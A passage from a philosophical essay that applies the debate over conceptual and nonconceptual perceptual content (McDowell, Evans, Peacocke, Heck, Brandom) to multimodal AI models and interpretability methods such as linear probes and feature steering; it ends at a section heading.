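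I think the underlying disagreement is about what the woman's reason for her belief is. If it is her experience, something in that experience must bear on whether the belief is true, and McDowell's demand for conceptual content is at least natural. If her reason is the bicycle's being there, and her experience only puts her in touch with it, the experience might do this without having conceptual content. McDowell can still ask how she is able to treat the bicycle's presence as a reason. But she could do that by using her concepts when she judges, and he would need a further argument to show that they must already be active when she sees the bicycle.

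### A network whose every layer learned from words

McDowell was not writing about networks, and applying his view to them is an inference. The most promising way to do it starts from training. Take an encoder-free model that, like those of Chen and colleagues, learns only from its errors in predicting text. Write *L* for that error and **h**ᵢ = **W** **x**ᵢ for the image token that the first matrix makes from the pixels **x**ᵢ of patch *i*. Each training step then changes **W** in proportion to

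∂*L*/∂**W** = Σᵢ (∂*L*/∂**h**ᵢ) **x**ᵢᵀ

The first factor in each term measures how a small change in the image token would affect the prediction of words. If a difference between two patches never helps to predict a word, no training step favors preserving that difference in the matrix. The same holds for each later layer. Every stage of the model's vision was therefore trained with language from the start, and no layer holds a record of the scene that the model's concepts had no part in shaping.

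This is a fairly strong argument against a Given in such networks, but it doesn't cover the vectors of an image-only encoder such as DINOv2. **W** also starts out as random numbers, and some of what it passes on may be left over from them. Finally, captions mention colors, positions and sizes as well as objects, so training on words may well reward a first layer that does little more than record color and place.

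The more serious problem is that concepts can help form something without being at work in it. An optician grinds reading glasses to suit the size of ordinary print, but the glasses don't do any of the reading. Likewise, language may explain why the first matrix has the values it does, although nothing like the use of a concept happens when that matrix multiplies an image patch.

Longworth (2023), in *Review of Reason in Nature*, distinguishes three readings of the claim that rationality shapes human perception. From weakest to strongest, they are that fully understanding human perception requires understanding human rationality, that particular features of our rationality put particular constraints on our perception, and that some of the same principles govern both. An argument from training history supports a counterpart of the second reading for models, that the need to predict words constrains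 what the early layers keep. McDowell's idea that the same capacities operate in seeing and in judging is closer to the third.

### Kantian readings of generative models

In a 2024 article, M. Beatrice Fazi argued that a language model's output is "synthetic" in Kant's sense, where synthesis means combining many representations into a whole. In her reply to critics, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, she clarifies that she means the unity of a structure, not of a self. On her view, a language model builds a "world within" out of relations among its representations. It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it connects neither word to actual water. She reserves judgement on whether such a system understands anything.

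In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson draws on Davidson to question whether a separate world of this kind makes sense. Denson argues that we can recognize a model's fabrications as mistakes only because we take most of its output to be about the world we share with it. Fazi answers that the mistake exists only for the human reader, not for the model, whose output merely continues a pattern.

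Neither position gives much support to a McDowellian reading of vision. Fazi's closed world of mutually supporting representations looks rather like what McDowell feared, a system of thought that nothing outside it can correct. McDowell used that picture to show that a theory had gone wrong, whereas Fazi finds it an exciting subject for research. Her argument also concerns text-only models. A camera gives a multimodal model some contact with the outside world, so her premise that the system has no sensory access to the world does not apply to it.

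Denson's one remark about multimodal models is that the language model provides the concepts, and so plays the role of what Kant called the understanding. That suggests two stages, in which an encoder produces an output and a language model classifies it. McDowell rejects this division of labor in the human case. Denson leaves open whether Kant's kinds of synthesis can be separated. If they can't, the two-stage picture fails, but their inseparability would have to be shown for the networks and not just for Kant.

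### What the frog's eye tells the frog

McDowell published "The Content of Perceptual Experience" in the same year as *Mind and World*, and it bears more directly on interpretability than the book does. In it, he criticizes Daniel Dennett for explaining what a person is aware of in terms of content that mechanisms inside her have already produced. McDowell discusses a study in which neuroscientists described what the frog's eye "tells" the frog's brain. Certain cells in the eye respond to small, dark, moving things, such as flies.

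McDowell doesn't object to this way of talking, and he thinks science may need it, but he takes it to be a metaphor. The cells respond to physical signals, and it is only *as if* they were passing on news about a fly. It is the frog that is aware of the fly, and the mechanism in its eye helps make that awareness possible. Describing what makes seeing possible is different from saying what seeing is. People, unlike frogs, have reasons, but the same point about mechanisms applies to them.

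This undercuts any quick inference from what a layer represents to whether McDowell's thesis is true. If researchers find that the vector for one patch of the bicycle's frame lies close to the vector for the word "bicycle", McDowell could say that the layer has an interesting kind of as-if content but is still a piece of mechanism. If the vector records only a red diagonal band, he could accept that too, since he never claimed that concepts are present at every stage of visual processing, and the light-sensitive cells in a human eye have none.

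Either result would bear on McDowell's view only if the model is a subject that can hold beliefs for reasons, and the activations in that layer are its experience rather than part of the machinery that makes its experience possible. If both were true, a layer without concepts would be a counterexample to McDowell, and a conceptually structured layer would be an instance of what he describes. Fazi does not establish the first condition, because the unity she finds belongs to a structure and not to a self. The second is even harder to establish, because there is no settled way to tell which of a network's many layers, if any, would be its experience.

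In *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, Nagase (2026) argues that, for McDowell, an ability is conceptual because of the role it plays in its owner's life, and that McDowell was never interested in the computational format of perceptual content. A chess player, for example, learns to see that a rook is the piece that matters, and gets better at seeing this by thinking about how the pieces affect one another. Nagase calls an ability systematically rational if its owner can improve it in this way, and holds that such rationality comes in degrees and is not confined to humans.

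By that standard, the relevant facts are about learning. Suppose a user tells LLaVA that the bicycle is part of a mural. The reply may change, but the image tokens that precede the user's words don't. That alone proves little, since a person's eyes would also respond to the paint in much the same way after she had been told. But she can go on to learn what gives a painted bicycle away, such as the missing shadow or the brick showing through the spokes, and next time she may see it as painted from the start. LLaVA's parameters do not change in conversation, and when it is retrained, engineers are responsible for the improvement. A system that detected its own error, worked out which features had caused it and trained itself to pick them up would come considerably closer to meeting the standard.

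## Evans, Peacocke and Heck: perception has content without concepts

Sellars treats sensation as only a cause of knowledge, and McDowell treats experience as already conceptual. Gareth Evans argued for a third view in *The Varieties of Reference*, which McDowell edited and published in 1982 after Evans's death. In this view, perception supplies information about the world without using concepts. Such a perceptual state represents things as being some way, so it can be accurate or inaccurate.

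Suppose the wall is really a mirror and the bicycle stands behind the woman. Her experience then wrongly represents a red surface a few meters in front of her. A scientist specifying exactly how it represents that surface might mention the surface's saturation or its slant in degrees. The woman may have no concept of saturation, but on Evans's view her experience has this content anyway. Sellars distinguished picturing from meaning, whereas defenders of nonconceptual content hold that states like hers have content in their own right.

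The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) traces the disagreement with McDowell to two assumptions. The first is that a description of someone's mental state must respect how she takes the world to be. For example, her belief about a bicycle shouldn't be reported in the language of particle physics, even though particles make the belief true. The second is that how she takes the world to be depends on which concepts she has. McDowell accepts both, while Evans's followers accept only the first because they think people can see things they have no concepts for.

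### A test for having a concept

To find out whether perception uses concepts, one needs a way of telling when somebody has a concept. Evans proposed that thinking "the bicycle is red" takes two abilities, one for thinking of the bicycle and one for thinking of a thing as red, and that each must be usable without the other. This gives the Generality Constraint:

If a thinker can think *F*(*a*) and can think *G*(*b*), she can also think *G*(*a*) and *F*(*b*).

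Someone who can think that the bicycle is red and that the wall is damp should also be able to think that the bicycle is damp and that the wall is red. A creature that could think of red only in connection with ripe fruit could not do this.

Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* (2007), distinguishes a weak form of the constraint from a strong one. The weak form requires only that the thinker's abilities follow this pattern. A tourist whose phrase book lists every combination of ten nouns and ten adjectives meets it, even though she looks up each of the hundred sentences separately. The strong form requires that the pattern hold *because* the thinker uses the same ability in *F*(*a*) and in *G*(*a*). This would also explain why someone who learns a new concept can immediately apply it to everything she already knows how to think about. Heck argues that Evans and McDowell had the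 strong form in mind when they disputed whether perception is conceptual. That makes McDowell's claim bold and, in Heck's view, empirical, so it is surprising that philosophers have mostly argued for it without empirical evidence.

### Ways of filling the space around a perceiver

Anyone who denies that experience contains concepts still has to explain what it contains instead. Christopher Peacocke gave the most developed answer in 1992, which he called scenario content.

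Begin with an origin and a set of axes fixed to the perceiver's body. For every point around her that she can visually tell apart from its neighbors, specify whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. Let *w* stand for one complete way of filling the space around her. Her experience is compatible with some of these ways and rules out the rest. Its content is the set *C* of those that it leaves open, and

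the experience is accurate if and only if *w*₀ ∈ *C*

where *w*₀ is how the space is actually filled. The content is a set because her vision settles only so much. Two ways of filling the space that differ only in details too fine for her to see both belong to *C*.

None of this requires the woman to have the concepts used in the description. Describing what she sees as a set of filled spaces also suits the way people see distance, because it captures the distance without using a unit. She sees the bicycle at a definite distance from her, but not in any particular unit, such as meters or feet.

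Peacocke recognized that perception must have more than scenario content. When a square is turned by 45 degrees, a person may see it as a tilted square or as an upright diamond. The surfaces are in the same places either way, so *C* is the same, but the two experiences differ. Peacocke therefore added a second layer, "proto-propositional" content, which consists of objects, properties and relations. Someone who sees a square sees a symmetry about the lines that bisect its sides, and someone who sees a diamond sees one about the lines that bisect its angles. Seeing either symmetry doesn't require the concept of symmetry. Michael Tye prefers a simpler account, on which the experience of a square also represents the figure as tilted and the experience of a diamond represents it as upright. Arnon Cahen has a more basic worry about scenario content. It may describe well how things look, but it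 specifies content from the outside, which fits poorly with the idea that an experience gives the perceiver a reason of her own.

### Red₂₇, red₂₉ and "that shade"

Evans's best-known argument is about color. A woman looking at two paint chips side by side, in the nearly identical shades red₂₇ and red₂₉, sees that they differ. She has the concept of red and perhaps of crimson, but unless she works with colors she has no concept of red₂₇. Her experience still seems to represent that specific shade, so it represents something she has no concept of.

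McDowell replied that she can think of the shade as "that shade" while she looks at it. Such a concept is demonstrative, meaning that it picks out its object by pointing rather than by description. He added that she must be able to keep thinking of the shade for at least a short time after the chip is gone, because otherwise her supposed thought would be too closely tied to the chip to count as a thought about its shade.

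Sean Kelly used this condition against him in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001). Kelly's version, the re-identification condition, requires that someone with a demonstrative concept of a thing can reliably recognize it as falling under that concept when she meets it again. To support it, he imagines a man who can always tell a triangle from a square when he sees both. When an examiner then shows him the same triangle ten times, he says five times that it is the shape that was on his left before and five times that it isn't. Kelly concludes that this man has no concept of "that shape", even though he can see that it differs from the square. Color vision may be similar, because people can probably discriminate more shades side by side than they can recognize after a pause. Where that happens, they see a shade without having a demonstrative concept of it.

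Kelly says it is an empirical question whether people really are in this position. But McDowell claims that experience *must* be conceptual, so even the possibility is a problem for him.

A conceptualist could drop the memory requirement, as Chuard recommends in *Demonstrative Concepts Without Re-Identification*. Kelly himself doubts McDowell's reason for it. While the woman is looking at the chip, she can think that its color is darker than an apple's and lighter than a Burgundy's, which seems to be all that the Generality Constraint requires. But without the memory requirement, another difficulty becomes more pressing. Her seeing the shade appears to explain how she can think "that shade". If so, the seeing comes first and can't consist in having the thought. Bill Brewer, who sides with McDowell, answers that having the experience *is* entertaining a content that includes "that shade",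 so the experience doesn't cause her to have the concept.

To reach his conclusion, McDowell needs to show that the woman could not see a shade without having a concept for it. Even if the demonstrative reply succeeded completely, it would show only that she has a concept available for every shade she sees.

### Infants, animals and the price of a concept

Peacocke has come to think that infants and animals provide the most important reason to believe in nonconceptual content. A dog can see a brown tree on green grass, and its experience is presumably much like ours. If the dog has no concepts, its experience must represent the tree without them, and so must whatever part of our experience we share with it.

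The premise that such creatures lack concepts needs defending. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees until they lost interest. Their interest returned when the screen appeared to swing through a solid object behind it. Evidently they had expected the object to stop it. Elizabeth Spelke takes such results to show that infants have an early concept of an object. But an infant may use this ability only to track moving objects, and be unable to combine it with her other thoughts. In that case she fails the Generality Constraint, and her expectation has content without being conceptual.

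The argument therefore depends on how much it takes to have a concept. If having a concept of *F*s takes only the ability to tell them from other things and act accordingly, then almost any evidence that an infant represents something is evidence that she has a concept of it. By that standard, a network that merely groups bicycles together would have a concept of them.

*Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) suggests that an animal's mental state could have the format of a proposition even if the animal lacks the concepts needed to specify its content. If this makes sense, then "without concepts" can mean either that a creature need not have mastered those concepts or that its states are not conceptually structured.

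### Two claims under one name

Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, had already drawn a distinction of this kind. The *state view* is that someone can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content. The *content view* is that perceptual states have a different kind of content from beliefs. Crowther (2006), in *Two conceptions of conceptualism and nonconceptualism*, puts the contrast as one between what a subject must possess and what a content is composed of. Since these are separate questions, they allow four positions, which an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out:

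| | The content is composed of concepts | The content is of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| **The perceiver must have the concepts** | Pure conceptualism, McDowell's view | Mixed: only a trained eye can have the experience, but what it represents is a layout of surfaces |
| **The perceiver need not have them** | Mixed: an infant sees just what an adult could believe, without the adult's concepts | Pure nonconceptualism, Evans's view |

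The mixed positions are attractive partly because people commonly say they believe exactly what they see, which is easy to explain if seeing and believing have the same kind of content.

The arguments from shades and from infants concern what the perceiver has mastered. They support the bottom row of the table but do not settle which of its two columns is right. José Luis Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio think that reflection does settle this. Bermúdez asks why belief should require concepts when perception does not, and he finds no good answer except that they have different kinds of content. Toribio argues that if a description of content must respect how the creature takes the world to be, nobody can properly ascribe conceptual content to a creature without concepts. The blog post *Yes, We Can* also argues from a claim about the subject to a claim about content, but it starts from whether the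 subject must *exercise* the concepts, since a person can have a concept that plays no part in what she is now seeing.

### A shade in an image token

The difference between the two views matters when researchers find something in a vector that the model can't put into words. Suppose they photograph the bicycle painted red₂₇ and again painted red₂₉, against many backgrounds but always with its frame in the same square of LLaVA's grid. They train a probe on that square's image token, taken at the connector's output. The probe can tell the two shades apart in new photographs, but the model calls both shades "red".

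This is some evidence for a counterpart of the state view, in that the token can encode a shade for which the model has no concept. It is only some evidence, because lacking a word is not the same as lacking a concept. The model might still manage a version of "that shade". The researchers should show it one bicycle and then a second, and ask whether the shades match. If it answers at random however they put the question, the case is much better. (Measuring how often models encode such unreported detail is a separate, empirical task.)

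Nothing here bears on the content view yet. The probe could succeed if the token had the form

**h** = **s**(shade) + **p**(place)

in which the part **s** is the same wherever in the picture the shade occurs. It could also succeed if

**h** = **g**(shade, place)

and **g** mixed the two so thoroughly that going from red₂₇ to red₂₉ changed the vector in a different direction at every place. In the first case the token has a reusable part for the shade, which later layers could combine with other things, as the strong Generality Constraint demands of thoughts. In the second case it has none. A probe trained and tested on a single square can't distinguish them. Even a reusable part would not make the content conceptual, because maps have reusable parts too. A cartographer prints the same symbol for every church.

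### Maps and the structure of content

Heck's own argument for the content view begins with maps. Most people have a mental map of the city they live in, and it differs from a collection of beliefs about where things are. Someone can believe that the museum is *not* by the river, or that it is by the river *or* by the station, but no map is the negation of another map or the disjunction of two maps. Maps are also corrected differently. Someone who finds that a café has moved can shift one marker, which changes the café's relations to everything around it at once. In a list of beliefs, they would have to replace many sentences.

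One could still write out everything on the map as a long conjunction, but there would be countless ways to do it, and its grammar would explain nothing about how she uses the map. Heck takes this as a reason not to ascribe such structure to the map's content. That content is a *spatial distribution*, an arrangement of things in a space.

Heck thinks that visual experience is similar. Strictly speaking, nothing ever looks merely blue. The sky looks one exact shade and the sea another, and Heck suspects that the two experiences share no element corresponding to "blue" until a later stage groups them. Vision may also break the Generality Constraint. A small part of a wall can look uniform in color, but a person may be unable to say whether two distant patches in a grid of blues look the same, even if they are. Perhaps vision represents "same color as" only for neighboring points. Heck offers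 this as a conjecture for psychologists to test.

Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, conclude that the cognitive maps mammals use to find their way are probably nonconceptual, because their structure seems to differ from that of beliefs and desires. *Allocentric navigation is computationally universal* argues that a mind limited to maps could still do a lot with them. It proves that navigation with items stored at locations on a map can in principle carry out any computation, and the proof does not require those items to have a language-like structure.

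Evidence for the content view would come from how LLaVA uses its 576 image tokens. Their arrangement, with one token for each square of the image, may resemble a map in Heck's sense, but LLaVA's designers chose that grid, and later layers might combine the tokens in the way they combine words.

### Vision before anything is learned

Philosophers call early visual processing subpersonal because it goes on inside a person without being something she does or notices. Müller (2005) argues in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* that some of this processing must have nonconceptual content, because otherwise nobody could learn to see.

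Müller's argument starts from John Searle's story of a man in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and never learns what they mean. Connecting a camera to the room wouldn't help, since its signals would only give the man more characters. A newborn with nothing but signals from her eyes would be no better off. But infants do learn to see, so something unlearned must already arrange the signals in space, with edges and areas, well enough for the infant to tell one object from another. Müller concludes that there is an innate visual module, which is encapsulated, at least at first, so beliefs and other knowledge can't affect it. He places its output near David Marr's 2½-D sketch, a description of the visible surfaces from the viewer's position. This output represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be correct or incorrect. Because the module is innate,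 its output can't depend on concepts that the person acquires later.

Müller also argues that conceptual content should lead to belief, and that the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't lead people who know about it to believe the lines are unequal. This is less convincing, because a person can suppose that the lines are unequal without believing it, and a supposition is certainly conceptual.

In later work with Athanassios Raftopoulos, Müller went further and argued that insulation from the rest of the mind is both necessary and sufficient for nonconceptual content. A good objection starts with an experiment by Hansen and colleagues (2006), who asked people to adjust the color of a pictured banana until it looked gray. Participants made it slightly bluish, and when it was really gray they still saw it as a little yellow, so their knowledge of bananas seems to have affected the color they saw. But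 as Fiona Macpherson points out, someone who had never heard of bananas could have the same experience of a yellowish patch. Concepts can help cause an experience without being needed to have it. Measuring how far text influences a network's early image processing will therefore not by itself show whether the content there is conceptual.

Müller's argument about infants is hard to carry over to models. Gemma-4 12B learned its first matrix and both of its position tables in training, so it began with very little that resembles an innate visual module, yet it learned to identify objects in pictures. Müller could reply that its vectors still mean nothing *to the model*, like the characters in Searle's room. If that reply fails, the model is a counterexample to the claim that learning to identify objects requires such a module.

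### Whether this is the Given again

This leaves McDowell's main objection, that experience without conceptual content could not justify a belief. Hanna (2011), in *The Myth of the Given and the Grip of the Given*, replies that McDowell has the wrong target. On his view, the Myth of the Given concerns raw sensation, which has no structure until concepts are applied to it, whereas nonconceptual content already represents things. Hanna calls the confusion of the two "the Myth of the Myth".

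Hanna thinks McDowell's argument also assumes, wrongly, that all reasons work by inference. When a woman reaches for a handlebar, her experience locates it relative to her own body and guides her hand. For Hanna, this experience is itself a reason, one of "the body's own reasons", and it can support her belief about where the handlebar is.

Hanna gives up the state view. He agrees with McDowell that a person may lack a concept, such as the concept of a cardinal, while the content of her experience is entirely conceptual. To show that some content is nonconceptual, he imagines a speaker who circles both hands in the air while explaining a point of logic. Hanna argues that the listener is using her concepts to follow the logic, yet she sees the hands clearly, so she must be seeing them without concepts. The weak step is the assumption that she can't use her concepts for two things at once.

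Other replies stay closer to ordinary reasoning. Heck holds that a belief can be rational in light of an experience with nonconceptual content, because the woman's reason is how the bicycle looks, not a further belief about how it looks. Peacocke argues that having the concept *square* partly consists in being disposed to apply it when things look square in the nonconceptual way, so the look is automatically a reason for the judgement. Brewer objects that this doesn't explain how the perceiver herself appreciates that the look is a reason.

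Hanna avoids the version of the Given he describes, because his nonconceptual content is not raw sensation. But Sellars's target was broader, and would include a bodily grasp of the world that justified beliefs without any help from learned concepts. Hanna's best defense is his remark that this grasp justifies beliefs only in combination with a rational creature's other capacities. An infant's experience could then represent the world, accurately or not, without yet giving her a reason to believe anything.

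## Whether the debate applies to models, and how it can be tested

Sellars, McDowell and Evans disagree about where concepts enter perception, but they all assume that people have concepts. Someone could accept any of their accounts and still hold that a multimodal model has none. If so, neither the first matrix of Gemma-4 12B nor its last layer is conceptual, and no experiment could find a point between them where concepts begin.

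### The case that models have no concepts

The best argument for this comes from Robert Brandom, a philosopher who developed Sellars's account of meaning into inferentialism, the theory that a thought's content depends on what follows from it and what it follows from. In *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, Brandom (2008) imagines a wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey", which includes cats and doorknobs but not dogs or window shades. A person with the wand can sort everything correctly and still have no idea what she has found out about the cat, because nothing follows from its being grivey. "Grivey" is therefore only a label, since a word must have consequences to describe something.

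That is why a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things lacks the concept of red. It can't conclude that the thing is colored, or that it isn't green all over. For Brandom, it doesn't matter whether a creature learned to sort things or was born able to, or whether it can combine simple labels into complicated ones. A network that has learned from millions of photographs to sort bicycles from everything else may still do no more than the wand.

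For an inferentialist, an inference is more than one sentence regularly following another. So although a language model, unlike the parrot, readily produces sentences saying that red things are colored and that bicycles have wheels, this doesn't by itself show that it is making inferences. Someone who asserts that a bicycle is red commits herself to its being colored, and others may ask what entitles her to say that it is red. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains that, on Brandom's account, speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. It argues that models only generate candidate moves in this game and that humans decide what standing the moves have. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that adults who correct a child treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas training only adjusts a model until its outputs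 fit a pattern. For Sambrotta, even a chatbot that withdraws a claim when challenged is only simulating assertion.

If this is right, no layer contains a concept, because nothing a model does with its activations makes it answerable to anyone.

One weak part of the case is Sambrotta's inference, from how models learn, that they have mastered only which words tend to follow which. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes a system's training objective for a full account of what the system does. Their criticism does not affect the point about answerability, which no finding about activations could refute.

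Inferentialists also disagree about machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* (2007), Brandom sees no point in denying that a machine is really talking if nobody can tell it from a human speaker, however long and wide-ranging the conversation. He thinks the important question is whether an algorithm could build the ability to talk out of simpler abilities, as long division is built out of multiplication and subtraction. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that multimodal models could fit what Brandom calls strong inferentialism, in which a concept's role includes the perceptions that prompt its use as well as its links to other concepts.

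As a compromise, Brandom also lets us count mere labels as concepts of a humble kind, as long as we don't credit them with the consequences that descriptions have. This makes the question about layers answerable again. A state at one layer may only sort patches, while at a later layer the same sorting may affect the model's output about brakes and engines. Researchers can look for that change without deciding whether the model is committed to anything.

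### Whether activations represent anything

A separate doubt is whether the hidden layers of a neural network contain representations at all. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito, 2023) contrasts these layers with a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine's symbols stand for things because whoever set it up decided what they stand for, but nobody did this for the hidden layers. On this view, researchers who find representations there are relying on a philosophical theory in which minds work with inner symbols for the things in a ready-made external world.

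Engineers reply that a layer's activations must represent something, because they often take activations from one network and use them successfully in another task. Beckmann and colleagues answer that these are representations "for the scientist", who chose to use them that way. They add that each activation vector belongs to one image rather than to a general property, and that nobody can recover the image from it exactly.

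This argument works well against anyone who expects to find a single symbol for "bicycle" in the network, but less well against Sellars's picturing or Churchland's maps, which need neither symbols nor anyone to assign them meanings. Maps also leave things out, so a vector can represent a scene even if the image can't be recovered exactly from it. Still, "for the scientist" is a fair warning about probes, because a scientist trains the probe and the network never runs it. To answer this doubt, researchers need evidence that the network itself uses what the probe found.

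### The part a concept plays

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) have since helped to set out what such evidence would look like in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, where they argue that language models form states that function much as concepts do. Their main example is a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic researchers linked to the Golden Gate Bridge. Activity along this direction rises when the bridge is mentioned in any of several languages or shown in a picture, and it reaches its highest values only for that bridge.

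Anthropic researchers tested whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature affects what the model says, since a skeptic can object that any system that compresses its data well will have parts that correlate with things in the world. When they fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects the model's answers in a way that fits the feature's supposed content.

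Concepts can also be applied wrongly, and Beckmann and Queloz describe two ways to make sense of this for a model. The first relies on people assessing the model's outputs as right or wrong. The second is that if training preserved a state because it tracked the bridge, then tracking the bridge is the state's function, and its activation for anything else is an error. An inferentialist will point out that a heart also has a function and can fail at it, yet isn't answerable for anything. The functional account is compatible with this because it claims only that models have a counterpart of concepts.

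Such a counterpart for the bicycle would support classification, recombination and inference. In *classification*, it would respond to bicycles of every sort, and nothing else would activate it fully. In *recombination*, it would combine with states for colors and places, including in combinations new to the model. To test *inference*, researchers could replace the bicycle state with the motorcycle state. If the model's output changes to "motorcycle" but its answers still indicate that the thing has no engine, the state is only a label. If its answers about engines and fuel change as well, the state has consequences for inference, which the parrot's squawk lacks.

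The inference test also helps with a problem that Räz (2023) describes in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. Researchers pick out a concept by collecting examples of it, but the examples always fit more than one concept. A network that learned to recognize airfields and hangars also seemed to have acquired the concept of an airplane, but it may have been responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Being an airplane has different implications from being a shiny tube, so the state's effects can help to tell the two concepts apart.

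Recombination depends on how a network processes its states as well as how it structures them. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, points out that a network can learn a separate response for each region of its inputs, so that the right response in one region is little guide to the right response in another. Shea calls this content-specific computation. Judging whether two things have the same color could instead use one operation that applies to any pair of shades, familiar or not. Shea argues that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and connect them.

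Psychologists have long faced similar questions about infants, animals and people with brain injuries, and *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) recommends their methods for AI. It also suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. A psychologist can often take one success by a child as a sign of related abilities, but doing the same with a model is riskier, so researchers should test classification, recombination and inference separately.

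### Concepts before pictures

LLaVA's language model was trained on a great deal of text before it was given any images. Many critics of language models would say that it had no concepts at that point, because thought must be grounded in the senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that thought doesn't need this grounding. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses but can prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and he finds no good reason to think such a being impossible. If it could also exchange text with others, it could think about water or Barack Obama, because the words would connect it to those things. Chalmers does not claim that language models think, only that a lack of senses would not prevent them from thinking.

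Chalmers does see a limit with concepts such as red, because a thinker without sight could use the word knowledgeably and yet have only part of the concept. Whether a multimodal model could have the rest depends on what counts as sensing. He considers input from the environment, sensory experience, and analog representation (the continuous kind found in pictures) as possible marks of sensing. Image files provide input, but they are normally digital, and it is far from obvious that a model has experiences.

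We can study the functional question without first answering the one about experience. If text alone can give a language model working counterparts of the concepts "bicycle" and "red", it makes sense to ask how early in processing an image engages them. Chalmers also cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that models can learn much of the structure of color space from text. This complicates comparing image vectors with word vectors, because two systems might arrange colors similarly without either influencing the other.

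### Decodable, used, and there for the model

Suppose a linear probe identifies bicycles from a layer's activations, even in photographs it was not trained on. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates several conclusions people might draw from this: that the activations carry information about bicycles, that this information is useful for the system's goals, that its format is usable, and that the system uses it.

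Carrying information is easy. The output of the human retina already contains information about which objects are in view, though it takes further processing to make that information accessible. Let *Y* be whether the photograph shows a bicycle, and let *I* measure how much one thing reveals about another. If each layer works only from the one before it, then

*I*(*Y*; pixels) ≥ *I*(*Y*; layer 1) ≥ *I*(*Y*; layer 2) ≥ …

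Processing an image can preserve or lose information about the scene, but it can't add any. So if containing information about something were enough for having a concept of it, the raw photograph would have the concept of a bicycle as much as any layer of the network does.

What changes from layer to layer is the format, and a format is usable only relative to a decoder. An encrypted file is perfectly usable for someone with the key. Researchers usually settle on linear decoders, but this choice has an odd consequence for Gemma-4 12B. Its first step turns the pixels **x** of a patch into a vector **W****x**, leaving aside some rescaling and the code for position. A probe with weights **w** then computes

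**w** · (**W****x**) = (**W**ᵀ**w**) · **x**

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the raw pixels, and it gives exactly the same score. If a probe could detect bicycles from the output of this matrix, we would learn something about photographs of bicycles but nothing about how the model classifies them. For later layers, a probe on the pixels is a sensible baseline.

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can decode, researchers have to intervene. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar. A probe may be able to decode from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If researchers remove only that information and the model starts producing the wrong verb forms, it was using the information. Researchers can do the same with the exact shade of the bicycle. If removing it from the image tokens changes none of the model's answers, the model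 encodes the shade without using it, at least for the questions the researchers asked.

Even information that a model uses may not be content *for the model*, because content can be wrong, and calling a state wrong requires some standard for what it is supposed to track. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip her view. She reaches to the wrong side of a cup, and we would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is, although it carries as much information as before.

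Given such a standard, Millière and Buckner propose a test for misrepresentation. Suppose the model calls the red bicycle blue, and a probe on its image tokens also gives "blue". Researchers then shift the tokens until the probe gives "red", changing as little else as possible. If the model now answers "red", that is some evidence that its original state misrepresented the color and caused the wrong answer.

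Patrick Butlin doubts that learning to predict text can give a model's states the function of tracking the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that later training on human preferences can give them this function. Training on captions probably helps too, because penalizing a model for predicting "blue" in the caption for a photograph of a red bicycle favors states that track the bicycle's color.

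### Probes and coin flips

Probe results can also mislead about format, because the probe itself learns. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. The network can't have represented those labels, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe's ability to memorize.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers have twenty photographs of each of 400 objects, half of them bicycles. They train a probe on fifteen photographs of each object and test it on the other five. For the control task, they flip a coin once per object and label all its photographs with the result, so a green racing bike might be "heads" from every angle. The probe can then succeed on the test photographs only by recognizing individual objects.

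| | Bicycle or not | Heads or tails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using all 1,024 numbers | 96% | 91% | 5 points |
| Probe limited to 20 directions | 90% | 59% | 31 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference *selectivity*. The larger probe is more accurate, but it does almost as well on labels assigned by coin flip. Its 96 percent is therefore weak evidence that the layer groups bicycles together, and the smaller probe's 90 percent is better evidence.

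A linear classifier with *d* numbers per input can memorize any labelling of *d* + 1 points, unless the points line up in special ways. If the photographs of each object lie close together, the probe has to separate about 400 points in 1,024 dimensions, so it can fit any labels assigned by coin flips. With 20 directions, it is guaranteed to fit any labelling of only 21 points.

Researchers can also test the probe on bicycles that appeared in none of the training photographs, so that the probe can't succeed by memorizing individual objects. But neither check shows that the model uses the information. And if a linear probe fails, the model may still encode the information in some other format.

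### Five tests

The predictions below are inferences about what to expect from early image representations if a counterpart of Sellars's, McDowell's or Evans's view were true of a model. None of the three philosophers made predictions about networks.

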